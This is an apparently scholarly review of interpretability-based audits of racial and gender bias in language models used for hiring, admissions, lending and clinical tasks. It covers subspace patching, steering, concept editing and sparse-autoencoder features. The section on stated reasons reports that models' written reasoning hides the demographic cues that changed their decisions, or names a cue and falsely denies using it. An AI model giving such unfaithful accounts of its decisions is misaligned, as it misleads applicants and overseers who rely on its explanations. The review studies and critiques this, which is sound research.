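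3. Run the model on the target, and at one layer and one token replace only the part of the signal that lies in a candidate subspace $R$ with the source's part. With $H(t)$ and $H(s)$ for the two signals, $P_R$ for the operation that keeps the part inside $R$ and $P_R^{\perp}$ for the operation that keeps the rest, the new signal is
$$H(t)' = P_R^{\perp} H(t) + P_R H(s)$$
4. Compare the model's answer with the one from step 2, adjust $R$ by gradient descent to bring them closer, and repeat over many pairs.
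5. On new pairs, count how often the patched model gives the right answer. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The applicants' qualifications must differ. Patching the whole signal would transfer Deandre's poor grades along with his name, so a subspace can score well only if it carries the effect of the name but not the grades.

Nguyen and Tan balanced the answers in their test pairs, so guessing gives about 50%. Gemma's best accuracy was 85% on admissions (layer 10 of 18) and 84% on hiring (layer 12), both at the last token of the prompt. Llama reached 74% at best. At the last token of the name, Gemma reached only 66%, perhaps because names of different lengths misaligned the name tokens between source and target.

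The term "race subspace" overstates the finding. Gemma's subspaces have 500 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions and Llama's have 1,000 of 3,072, while three dimensions are enough to separate four groups. The subspaces were also trained only on decisions that change when the applicant's name changes. Names suggest sex, age and social class as well as race, and a subspace that encoded how much a name helps an applicant would score as well as one that encoded race.

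### Averaging out the difference

Nguyen and Tan tried two ways of using the subspaces to reduce racial bias. They either replaced the part of each applicant's signal that lay in the subspace with the average over all races or removed it. The table gives the acceptance rates in percent.

| Model and task | Change | BiasScore | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | None | 13.54 | 58.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 62.0 |
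| | Subspace averaged | 5.75 | 59.5 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 |
| | Subspace removed | 2.60 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 62.3 |
| | Random 500 dimensions removed | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma, hiring | None | 8.55 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| | Subspace averaged | 5.31 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| | Subspace removed | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama, admissions | None | 14.20 | 56.0 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
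| | Subspace averaged | 9.58 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 54.8 | 56.0 |
| Llama, hiring | None | 26.79 | 83.0 | 65.8 | 78.8 | 50.0 |
| | Subspace averaged | 37.84 | 19.8 | 68.8 | 54.5 | 84.5 |

Averaging cut Gemma's BiasScore by 57% on admissions and 38% on hiring, with little change in the overall acceptance rate. Prompting did not achieve a comparable reduction. But after averaging, the applicant's name still determined the outcome in about one in eight admissions cases, and applicants with White names now had the lowest acceptance rate. In Llama, averaging reversed the hiring bias and made it larger.

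The subspaces also transferred poorly. Nguyen and Tan applied Gemma's admissions subspace to hiring, where averaging cut BiasScore from 7.28 to 2.67. Removing a random subspace at that layer cut it to 3.95. Much of the benefit therefore did not depend on the choice of subspace. When they presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, averaging cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. However, a subspace learned on the bulleted list reduced the score on the sentences from 10.94 to 6.44. For Llama, no transfer meaningfully reduced the bias.

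### Routes that open only under patching

A subspace patch might also create the effect it seems to discover. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how. In a made-up admissions version, a layer has two directions. The activation along the first is +1 for White names and −1 for Black names, but no later component uses it. The activation along the second is always 0, although a higher value would push the model towards "Yes". Neither direction affects the model's answer in ordinary use.

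Now suppose that a search settles on the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching along $v$ from a White-named applicant $A$ into a Black-named applicant $B$ gives

$$B + (v \cdot A - v \cdot B)\,v = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second direction has changed from 0 to 1, and the model leans towards "Yes", as it would if the diagonal stored race. But the patch copied the difference from a direction that doesn't affect the output into one that is normally inactive.

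Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 small on the name task. A direction inside an MLP block seemed to encode which name comes first, though that block contributes almost nothing to Wang and colleagues' circuit. They expect the problem to be common inside MLP blocks because these compress a wide inner layer into a smaller output, so many inner directions have no effect. They suggest it also explains why Hase and colleagues found that edits work in layers where tracing had not found the fact, since an edit can activate a dormant route whether or not the layer stores the fact.

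A successful repair may offset the bias without removing its source. Suppose the made-up model favours White names by one point through a separate route, and one unit along the second direction also adds one point. Averaging along the diagonal moves White-named applicants to (½, −½) and Black-named applicants to (−½, ½). The second direction now gives Black-named applicants a one-point advantage, which exactly offsets the bias, but the original route is unchanged. On a prompt where the original bias was smaller or favoured Black names, the same correction would overshoot. Overshooting could explain Llama's reversal in hiring, but so could a badly fitted subspace.

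Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They first criticise Makelov and colleagues' test for illusions. The test splits a direction into the part that later computation uses and the part it ignores, and an illusion is suspected if patching only the used part has a much smaller effect than patching the whole direction. Wu and colleagues apply this to a toy network from the original paper, which copies its input $x$ into hidden units 1 and 3, leaves unit 2 at zero and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. Unit 3 therefore carries the answer. If $x = 1$ and a researcher patches in unit 3's value from a run with $x = 5$, the output becomes 5. Patching only the used part of that direction gives 1.8, so the test wrongly flags a correct explanation as a possible illusion.

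Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. On the name task, patching the suspect MLP directions switched GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Patching a direction in the residual stream switched it in about 70%. Makelov and colleagues had relied on how far the patch moved the logits, which can move a lot without changing the answer. For facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues insist that researchers train DAS on many examples and test it on others.

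This reply weakens the experiments, but a patch can still change a decision through a state that never arises in ordinary use. That matters for fairness because an applicant needs to know whether race affected the decision, not whether somebody could make it do so. Nguyen and Tan largely meet both sides' standards, since they patched the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the problem, and tested on separate examples, as Wu and colleagues require. The bulleted-list result is harder to explain away, because a variable that the model really used for race should still work when the layout changes.

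### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS has another weakness if researchers relax its assumption that the model encodes variables as straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with an unrestricted map between signals and variables, almost any algorithm counts as an abstraction of almost any network. The proof needs five conditions:

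- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer's signal is different for every input.
- Every layer has some signal that leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the network's layers in order.
- The network solves the task.

Intuitively, if no two inputs share a signal, a flexible enough map can treat each signal as an entry in a lookup table and send it wherever the algorithm requires.

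Sutter and colleagues tried this on the name task using Pythia models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, yet a non-linear map reached an interchange accuracy of 100%. Linear maps came close only in a fully trained model that had learned the task.

The theorem doesn't apply to Nguyen and Tan's subspaces, because DAS allows only linear maps. It also proves only that a perfect map exists, not that a map learned from limited data would work on new inputs, so held-out tests are still useful. But it rules out a neutral search, because a linear search could miss race if the model encodes it along a curve, and an unrestricted search would find it everywhere. The location a search finds also depends on which maps are allowed. In a small network for comparing pairs of inputs, Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps lost the variables in the last layer, whereas non-linear maps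 recovered them in every layer. "Gemma encodes race at layer 10" therefore means that a linear search works best there. This is a more extreme form of the problem of rival circuits for one behaviour.

### Realistic hiring prompts

Nguyen and Tan's applicant profiles are four lines long. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) instead used real résumés from IT workers, varied the name and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were leading commercial models in mid-2025, and open models from Google and Mistral with 12 to 27 billion parameters. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

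In the plain version, the warnings kept the gaps close to zero. Then Karvonen and Marks added details that an employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11, and gaps for the three commercial models reached 6 to 9 points with Meta's description. All the gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

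All of these models would have passed an audit that used only the plain prompt, and the effects of combining prompt details were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap under Meta's description, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the bias, but deleting it had almost no effect. Palantir's culture description and a job in Texas produced bias in the same direction.

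### Affine concept editing

To repair the open models, Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing, which shifts every applicant to a neutral point along one direction for race and one for gender:

1. Run the model on artificial decision prompts that mention members of two groups, and average each layer's signals for each group. Call the averages $\mathbf{r}_+$ and $\mathbf{r}_-$.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $\mathbf{u}$.
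3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction:
$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{r}_+ \cdot \mathbf{u} + \mathbf{r}_- \cdot \mathbf{u}\right)$$
4. While the model reads an application, move every signal $\mathbf{v}$ to that midpoint, at every token and in every layer:
$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \left(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{u} - b\right)\mathbf{u}$$

If signals for White names average 3 along $\mathbf{u}$ and those for Black names average 1, the midpoint is 2. Applicants at 2.7 and 0.9 both move to 2, and everything perpendicular to $\mathbf{u}$ stays the same. Plain ablation would set both to 0, a value typical of neither group. In early trials, ablation damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

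With editing, the gaps in the realistic prompts fell to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. Karvonen and Marks measured the cost on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
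| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The interview rates are for the realistic prompts, and Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes mainly to the correction of bias. Correcting bias can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size moves the average by at most 6 points if the new common rate lies between the old ones, but this model's average rose by 13.5 points, more than the gap itself.

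The edit worked across different prompts, whereas Nguyen and Tan's subspace had not. Karvonen and Marks took their directions from artificial text and applied them to real résumés, several companies and different instructions. Their models are much larger, which may be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that DAS optimises a subspace for its effect on one decision at the last token of one prompt, so it may pick up details of how that prompt turns a name into an answer. Affine editing uses only the average difference between groups, wherever it appears in the text, and does not use the decisions. Because it does not search for directions that change a decision, it also avoids favouring dormant routes, although its direction will still include anything else that differs between the two sets of names.

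An experiment by Karvonen and Marks bears on whether different cues to race feed into one signal, which an ordinary audit can't determine. They removed candidates' names and listed membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions. Shifting the race direction, which came from text that used other cues, removed most of this gap. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and networks, but shifting a direction built from other people's names would not obviously reduce a gap caused by prestige alone. This is the best evidence so far that an internal measurement can extend an audit's findings to a cue the audit did not cover.

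### A procedure for any task

In November 2026, *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* proposed a three-step method for any transformer: build counterfactual versions of the inputs, find the layer that matters, and steer it. The paper tested the method on TabPFN, a 12-layer transformer for tabular data, with race as the sensitive attribute. The two tasks were estimating the risk of a urinary tract infection in small children and predicting reoffending from the COMPAS data on defendants in Florida.

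The researchers made one set of counterfactuals by changing only the race entry. For the other set, a language model also changed features it predicted race would have affected, which is closer to what Kusner and colleagues meant by counterfactual fairness. An automatic check found that 32% of these rewritten medical records and 23% of the rewritten COMPAS records violated causal relationships estimated from the data, and the researchers discarded them.

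No layer accounted for much of the effect of race. Zeroing the most important one, layer 10, removed 1.6% of it. Steering that layer still reduced the effect in seven of eight combinations of steering direction and dataset, including some where the direction came from the other dataset, but increased it in the eighth. The largest reduction, 15 points of predicted probability on the medical data, lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. Directions based on the rewritten records reduced the effect less, with little loss of accuracy.

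The steering worked at a layer that carries 1.6% of the signal, so it is another repair that works without confirming a location. It adds the same vector to both versions of a record, which leaves the difference between them at that layer unchanged. The predictions can only move closer together because later layers respond less to the difference, for instance when the model is already so sure of one answer that nothing changes it. Affine editing, by contrast, removes the difference itself. The steering procedure is task-agnostic, but results from two tables with one small model are weak evidence that it would work on a hiring prompt.

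### Which group the models favour

Gemma 2B favoured applicants with White names, whereas every model that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Black candidates whenever a gap appeared. The two studies differ in their models, names, prompt lengths and warnings against bias, and no experiment has isolated the cause of the opposite results. The age of the model is a plausible factor, since only the oldest of the fourteen models that Gao, Jiang and Yan audited significantly favoured White names.

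The choice of model can't be the only factor, because the direction of the disparity also changes within a single model. When Nguyen and Tan left out the name and stated the applicant's race in a sentence, Gemma 2B accepted only 19% of White applicants, compared with 57% of Black, 68% of Asian and 71% of Latino applicants. They kept the instructions, qualifications and model the same. Résumé-ranking models vary as well. Seshadri and colleagues found that White women were most often the largest group in the top tenth with one embedding model, and White men with another.

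The direction of the bias therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, which limits what a circuit can explain. Suppose an auditor extracts a circuit from Gemma on the name prompts and measures bias as the White-minus-Black difference in the logit for "Yes". On the prompts that state race, this difference changes sign. If the same components produce both effects, the auditor has found something general about how Gemma handles race, but can't describe it as favoring one group. If different components produce them, the circuit doesn't explain the bias on the second kind of prompt, and removing it could leave that bias intact. Pooling both kinds of prompt doesn't solve this, because the two effects partly cancel and leave a small denominator in the faithfulness score.

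Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that the part of a model that encodes race may be more stable across prompts than the part that uses race to make a decision. If so, a circuit for the first part might carry over to new prompts, but an auditor would have to find the circuit for the second part again for each prompt, or at least test it on prompts that weren't used to find it.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

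Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is much easier than searching for subspaces. Using keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o, Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in this reasoning in settings where the commercial models showed a significant gap. They also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning about 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's identity.

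One example is a résumé with about 20 years of military IT experience. For Tamika Williams, the model wrote that her experience, degree and leadership made her worth an interview despite formatting issues. For Todd Baker, with the identical résumé, it wrote that the outdated format and the lack of experience at modern tech companies might keep him out of the top tier. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own.

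*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automated the search for such influences. A language model reads 30 sample applications, suggests attributes that might matter, and writes versions of each application with and without them. The target model then decides on both versions. An attribute counts as an unmentioned bias if it significantly shifts the decisions and the model cites it in no more than 30% of cases where the decision changed.

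Arcuschin and colleagues applied this method to seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Excluding Grok 4.1 Fast, they recorded 43 effects that the models did not mention: 22 for gender, all in favour of women, and 21 for race or ethnicity, all in favour of the minority group. Most shifted acceptance by 2 to 6 points. They also found preferences nobody had thought to test, such as one for formal writing in loan applications. When they planted hidden biases in a model as a check, the method detected 85% of them.

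Several entries on the list are versions of the same attribute, and some are false alarms, since only 67% of the effects have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. The language model that writes the variations may also change more than it should. But the direction of the effects agrees with Karvonen and Marks and did not depend on one hand-made set of résumés.

Grok mentioned demographic cues far more often, citing one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But mentioning a cue doesn't mean Grok said it influenced the decision. In loan decisions, Grok noted applicants' backgrounds and called them irrelevant. The method counts such a remark as a mention whether or not the background affected the decision. A model can omit a factor that affected its decision, or name the factor and falsely deny using it.

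Paired applications were enough to prove that the stated reasons were incomplete, without access to the models' internals. The case for internal evidence therefore needs more support, which Karvonen and Marks offer with the college experiment and a repair that works across prompts. They also tested whether internal evidence could warn of bias in advance. Before adding realistic details, they ranked sparse-autoencoder features by their influence on the choice between "Yes" and "No". Models with more race and gender features near the top of the ranking tended to show larger gaps once the details were added. When models reasoned in text, the demographic features showed up more clearly in late layers than in an analysis that started from the output. Karvonen and Marks tested few models, made many methodological choices, and got inconsistent results when they tried to predict which warning against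 bias would fail.

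## Race in mortgage decisions and in clinical text

A model can make the same decisions about applicants with typically Black and typically White names and still contain an internal signal that separates the two groups. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found such a signal in models that assess mortgage applications, and amplified it until the decisions changed. This shows that the signal can change decisions, but not that it does so without intervention. The paper is a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers and does not represent the Bank's views.

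### 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications

Tripathy and Buckmann built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, using 15 typically Black and 15 typically White names. Each application also gave a credit score, an income, a loan amount, the loan as a share of the property's value, and a US county. They gave the applications to Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 48 layers, and allowed only the answers "A" for approve and "B" for deny.

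Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The name changed the decision in 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White-named applicant and 10 in favour of the Black-named one. The model's confidence, measured as the difference between the logits for "A" and "B", did not differ significantly between the groups either. Approvals rose with credit scores, so the model was using the financial information.

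To compare the signals inside the model, they took the residual stream at the last token. For each pair $i$ and layer $l$, they subtracted the White-named application's signal from the Black-named one's, and averaged over all $N$ pairs:

$$\mu^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^l_{i,B} - h^l_{i,W}\right)$$

The length of this vector grew from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies a signal for race and suppresses it at the end, but their figures allow a less dramatic explanation. The vector was about 1% as large as the signal for a single application at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it grew roughly as fast as everything else in the stream. The final drop may be an artefact, because the software library they used normally reports the last layer's signal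 after rescaling it.

### Steering the decision

Tripathy and Buckmann then steered the model by adding the average difference between the groups to a layer's signals:

$$\tilde{h}^l = h^l + d\,\alpha\,\mu^l$$

Setting $d = +1$ pushes an application towards the average Black-named one, and $d = -1$ towards the average White-named one. The strength $\alpha$ ranged from 5 to 40, where 1 would add exactly the natural average difference. They tested four conditions on 100 pairs:

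| Name | Original decision | Push towards | Decisions that changed in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Approve | Black | Almost all, at strength 40 in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black | Approve | White | Far fewer |
| White | Deny | Black | Hardly any |
| Black | Deny | White | Hardly any |

The striking result comes from only the 32 White-named applications that Gemma had approved. The draft describes the pattern as a hidden bias that works in one direction, and often contrasts White approvals with Black denials. That comparison varies both race and the direction of the change. Gemma denied 73% of all applications, so an intervention that merely disturbs the model could turn approvals into denials more easily than the reverse. Comparing approved White-named applications with approved Black-named ones is fairer, and it still shows a difference.

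The pattern did not hold across models. Qwen2.5-14B also passed the paired audit, but steering worked best on applicants with Black names, and in later layers. If steering also changed those decisions from approval to denial, the same reasoning would imply that Qwen is biased against White applicants. Llama-3.1-8B passed the audit too, but steering produced no reliable changes. At the layers where steering had an effect, Llama put less than half of its probability on "A" and "B" together. The test allows no other answer, so it records a decision even when steering has broken the model.

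Steering Gemma's late layers had little effect, although the vector for the difference between the groups is longest there. To test whether the late difference was just noise, Tripathy and Buckmann took the vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10, which layer 24's vector could not do. They infer that the late layers hold a strong signal for race that the model has learned not to use. But they compared the vectors at equal strength without adjusting for length, and the late vector is much longer. The test shows that the late vector still pushes towards denial, but its length could explain why it did so more effectively.

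The placebo tests have the same weakness. Vectors built from pairs of names of the same race changed far fewer decisions, which suggests that swapping any two names isn't enough to produce the effect. But those vectors were also much shorter, so they shifted the model's activations less at any given strength. Scaling them to the length of the race vector would have made a stricter control.

Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace the signal to particular features. They ran sparse autoencoders on four layers, and the features that differed most between the groups had no recognisable connection to race. The signal may be spread over many features, or autoencoders with 16,000 features may be too coarse to isolate it. They also report that people can deliberately induce biased decisions in the model.

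### A signal that can act and a signal that does

The audit is already the experiment at natural strength, because replacing a White name with a Black one introduces the natural difference at every layer. This replacement changed 1.5% of the decisions.

In a made-up example, an applicant with a White name has an approve-minus-deny score of 1.8, and a Black name would lower any applicant's score by 0.05. The name then changes the outcome only for applicants who would score between 0 and 0.05 with a White name. If the effect is proportional to the signal's strength, making the signal 40 times as strong would lower this applicant's score by 2.0, to −0.2, and turn the approval into a denial. Amplifying the signal can therefore reverse a decision that it barely influences at its natural strength.

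The effect also may not grow in proportion to the strength. At strength 40, the added vector is about 40% as large as the whole signal for an application. A pair of names can differ by more than the average pair, so a strength of 5 may not be far outside the natural range, but 40 almost certainly is.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered one model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the natural change in activations between a prompt that demonstrates the task and one that doesn't. Vectors of natural size had little effect. In the translation model, the task's own direction worked better than other directions of the same length, but in the past-tense model several other directions also worked. Distinguishing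 these two cases requires control vectors of equal length.

In another case from the same study, an edit did change what the model computed from. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then edited its internal record of that state without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, against about 2% for control edits. When they changed the move, the answer changed accordingly. Comparable evidence for a lending model would show that editing its internal signal for race affects later steps in the same way as actually changing the name.

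Large interventions can also activate routes that ordinary inputs never use, like the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such routes in four language models, checked that they stayed inactive on every test prompt, and ran standard interventions on tasks that included choosing "he" or "she". They also trained a search for the gender direction on the altered models. For the kinds of route that show up in single neurons, 81 to 100% of the search's successes depended mainly on the planted routes. Measuring how far the edited signal was from natural signals did not reveal which successes were false.

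It is less clear whether such routes exist in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons working outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in Liu and Chen's restricted search on a grammar task. Their average-difference patches were at most 5 times the natural size, which is the low end of Tripathy and Buckmann's range.

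Two other studies give further reasons for caution about steering a model far in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving the model's signals along a curve fitted to its natural signals gave natural-looking outputs, while moving them in a straight line gave outputs that were far from natural. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works more reliably when the individual differences averaged to make the steering vector point in a consistent direction. Tripathy and Buckmann do not report how consistent the differences were across their name pairs.

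### Routes that cancel

A model can pass a paired audit even if something inside it depends on race. Suppose that, for every applicant, a Black name lowers the approval score by 0.6 through one route, perhaps an association with poorer neighbourhoods, and raises it by 0.6 through another, perhaps a correction the model learned when its developers trained it not to discriminate. The total effect is zero, so the audit finds no difference even with millions of cases. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) similarly splits total effects into direct and indirect ones.

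Cancellation within one applicant differs from the mortgage audit, where the name changed individual decisions but the 12 and 10 pairs nearly cancelled. Routes that cancel within one applicant do not change the decision, but they become a problem when a change to the prompt weakens only one of them. If a new instruction halved the correction in the example, a gap of 0.3 would open. In the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, gaps appeared when the prompts included realistic company details. Cancelling routes would explain this, but so would other mechanisms.

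Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, set out the arithmetic. When a researcher replaces the whole signal at every token of one layer with the signal from another input of the same length, the output changes exactly as much as if the input itself had changed. For a pair of mortgage applications, that is the audit's result. If the researcher splits the replaced signal into two perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the total:

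$$e_{\text{part}} + e_{\text{rest}} \approx T$$

If $T$ is zero and one part lowers the score by 0.6, the rest must raise it by about 0.6. In one example using a film review, a single learned direction moved the model's answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did, so the rest of the signal must have moved the answer in the opposite direction.

Opposing effects are therefore also easy to find. A search trained to find large effects will often find a part that strongly shifts the score in one direction, whether or not the network contains two separate mechanisms. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess in their experiments to the objective used to train the search. Evidence of real cancellation would have to come from divisions that exist in the network itself, such as its attention heads and MLP blocks. A researcher could patch each one with its natural signal from the other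 application and check whether some lower the score while others raise it. If the model ignored race, nearly all of these effects would be close to zero. Steering at 40 times the natural strength cannot distinguish a model that ignores race from one in which opposing effects cancel.

### Sex and race in clinical notes

Medicine offers an easier test, because a model that writes about a patient often has to specify the patient's sex and race. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, for short descriptions of invented patients with particular diseases. In its descriptions, 98% of patients with sarcoidosis and 94% of those with multiple sclerosis were female, compared with about 64% and 76% of actual patients in the United States.

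The researchers ran the model on "The patient is Male", stored the output of one MLP block at the word "Male", and inserted it at the end of the disease's name in the request. Layer 18 had the strongest effect. At its natural size, the patch did not change the patient's sex. At twice that size or more, every patient in the generated text was male, and the text remained fluent. A signal taken from "prostate" had the same effect. Patching also worked on sentences such as "The nurse was fired because", where a patch at five times the natural size switched "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 cases.

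In one case, Ahsan and colleagues did not need to amplify the signal. Inserting the signal for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, into requests about colon cancer raised the share of female patients from 8% to 96%. The need for amplification therefore varies with the signal and the prompt. Because all these patches test sufficiency, they show that layer 18 can set a patient's sex, but not that the model's own preference for women runs through that layer.

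The model described 69% of sarcoidosis patients as Black and 74% of hepatitis B patients as Asian, again well above the true shares. Patching a single layer shifted these proportions less than it had shifted the proportions for sex, even with amplification. Patching eleven neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that information about race is spread across more layers than information about sex.

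Ahsan and colleagues then applied the patches to clinical decisions. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced words that revealed sex with "patient", and assigned each case a sex or race by patching at twice the natural size. The model classified patients as at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when the patch made them female than when it made them male. The gap between Black and White patients was 8.25 points, with Black patients classified as at risk more often, though it varied widely across four wordings of the question. They also had the model rank possible diagnoses for two cases, one testing sex and the other race. The average position of the correct diagnosis differed by 0.24 places between the sexes and 0.08 between the races.

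Ordinary prompts also produced gaps in depression risk, of 3.6 points when the researchers stated the patient's sex and 4.3 points when they stated race. For sex, patching revealed nothing beyond what the prompt had shown. For race, patching produced a gap almost twice as large, either because the model is more careful when race is stated or because doubling the signal exaggerates its effect.

### A feature that raises risk and hardly matters

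Two members of the same team, Ahsan and Wallace, later published *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025). They trained a classifier on sparse-autoencoder features to predict a patient's race from hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mention race. In two Gemma-2 models, the most predictive feature activated on "African American", but also on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

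The researchers turned up the feature for Black patients while the models judged whether a patient might become belligerent. The share of patients judged a risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up features for White patients changed it by −1 and 9 points. The models' written explanations never mentioned race as a reason. Turning up the feature for Black patients also made the models describe the patient as Black in 100% and 78% of cases, so it did affect which race they reported. But the researchers chose how far to turn it up partly because that setting produced many "yes" answers, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary use.

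They then removed the feature, along with six to eight others related to race, to see how much the models depended on them in more realistic tasks, such as finding evidence of a condition in a patient's notes or deciding whether to give pain relief. Paired tests that changed only the stated race found a significant racial difference in the model's scores in all five combinations of task and model. Removing the race features changed the models' leaning towards "yes" by at most 2.9% and hardly reduced the racial differences. Adding a sentence telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the differences in four of the five combinations.

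The features did affect a simpler task, in which the models invented patients with cocaine abuse. Of these patients, 88% were Black. Removing the main race feature cut this to 46%, while instructing the models to avoid stereotypes cut it to 64%. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the models represent race fairly locally in simple tasks but entangle it with clinical information in complex ones.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, reached a similar conclusion by studying neurons instead of features. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on clinical notes that either state a patient's race or hint at it through language or country of origin. Their analysis pointed to words such as "African" and "black" for notes that named a race, and "Haiti" and "Caribbean" for notes that hinted at it. Reversing the most relevant neurons changed some biased predictions, but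 large effects remained. If different cues to race activate partly different signals, removing one signal will leave the others in place.

### Audits that steer instead of changing names

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, propose using steering itself as an audit. The auditor first removes direct references to sex or race from an application, then varies the attribute inside the model:

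$$h'_x = (h_x - \rho_x\,\hat{v}) + \lambda\, v$$

Here $h_x$ is the signal for application $x$, $v$ is the direction for gender or race, and $\hat{v}$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. Subtracting $\rho_x\hat{v}$ removes the application's existing signal along that direction. They then vary the strength $\lambda$ from −1 to 1, a range based on how strongly the concept appears in a separate set of sentences. They fit a straight line to the decisions across this range and report its slope. This keeps changes to the signal much closer to naturally occurring sizes than a strength of 40 does, though a loan application may never produce as strong a signal as a sentence full of gender stereotypes.

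The tests covered simulated court cases, credit scoring, admissions and medical questions. On admissions and medical questions, most models showed gaps below 1 point with either kind of audit, so steering doesn't find bias everywhere. The largest disagreements between the audits were on court cases and credit scoring. For credit scoring, the table shows the rate at which each model rated women as bad risks minus the rate for men, in percentage points. A negative number means the model rated men as bad risks more often.

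| Model | Sex stated in the application | Strongly male or female names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

The usual paired audit, which changes the stated sex, barely detected the gap in Llama and gave the opposite sign for Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance. Steering indicated a clear disadvantage for men in both. The third column uses names from American birth records that nearly always belong to people of one sex. With those names, the paired audit came much closer to the steering estimate in Llama and matched the direction of the steering estimates in all four models. Cyberey and colleagues present this as confirmation that steering measures a real risk. It also shows that an ordinary audit with better-chosen names would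 have found the gap.

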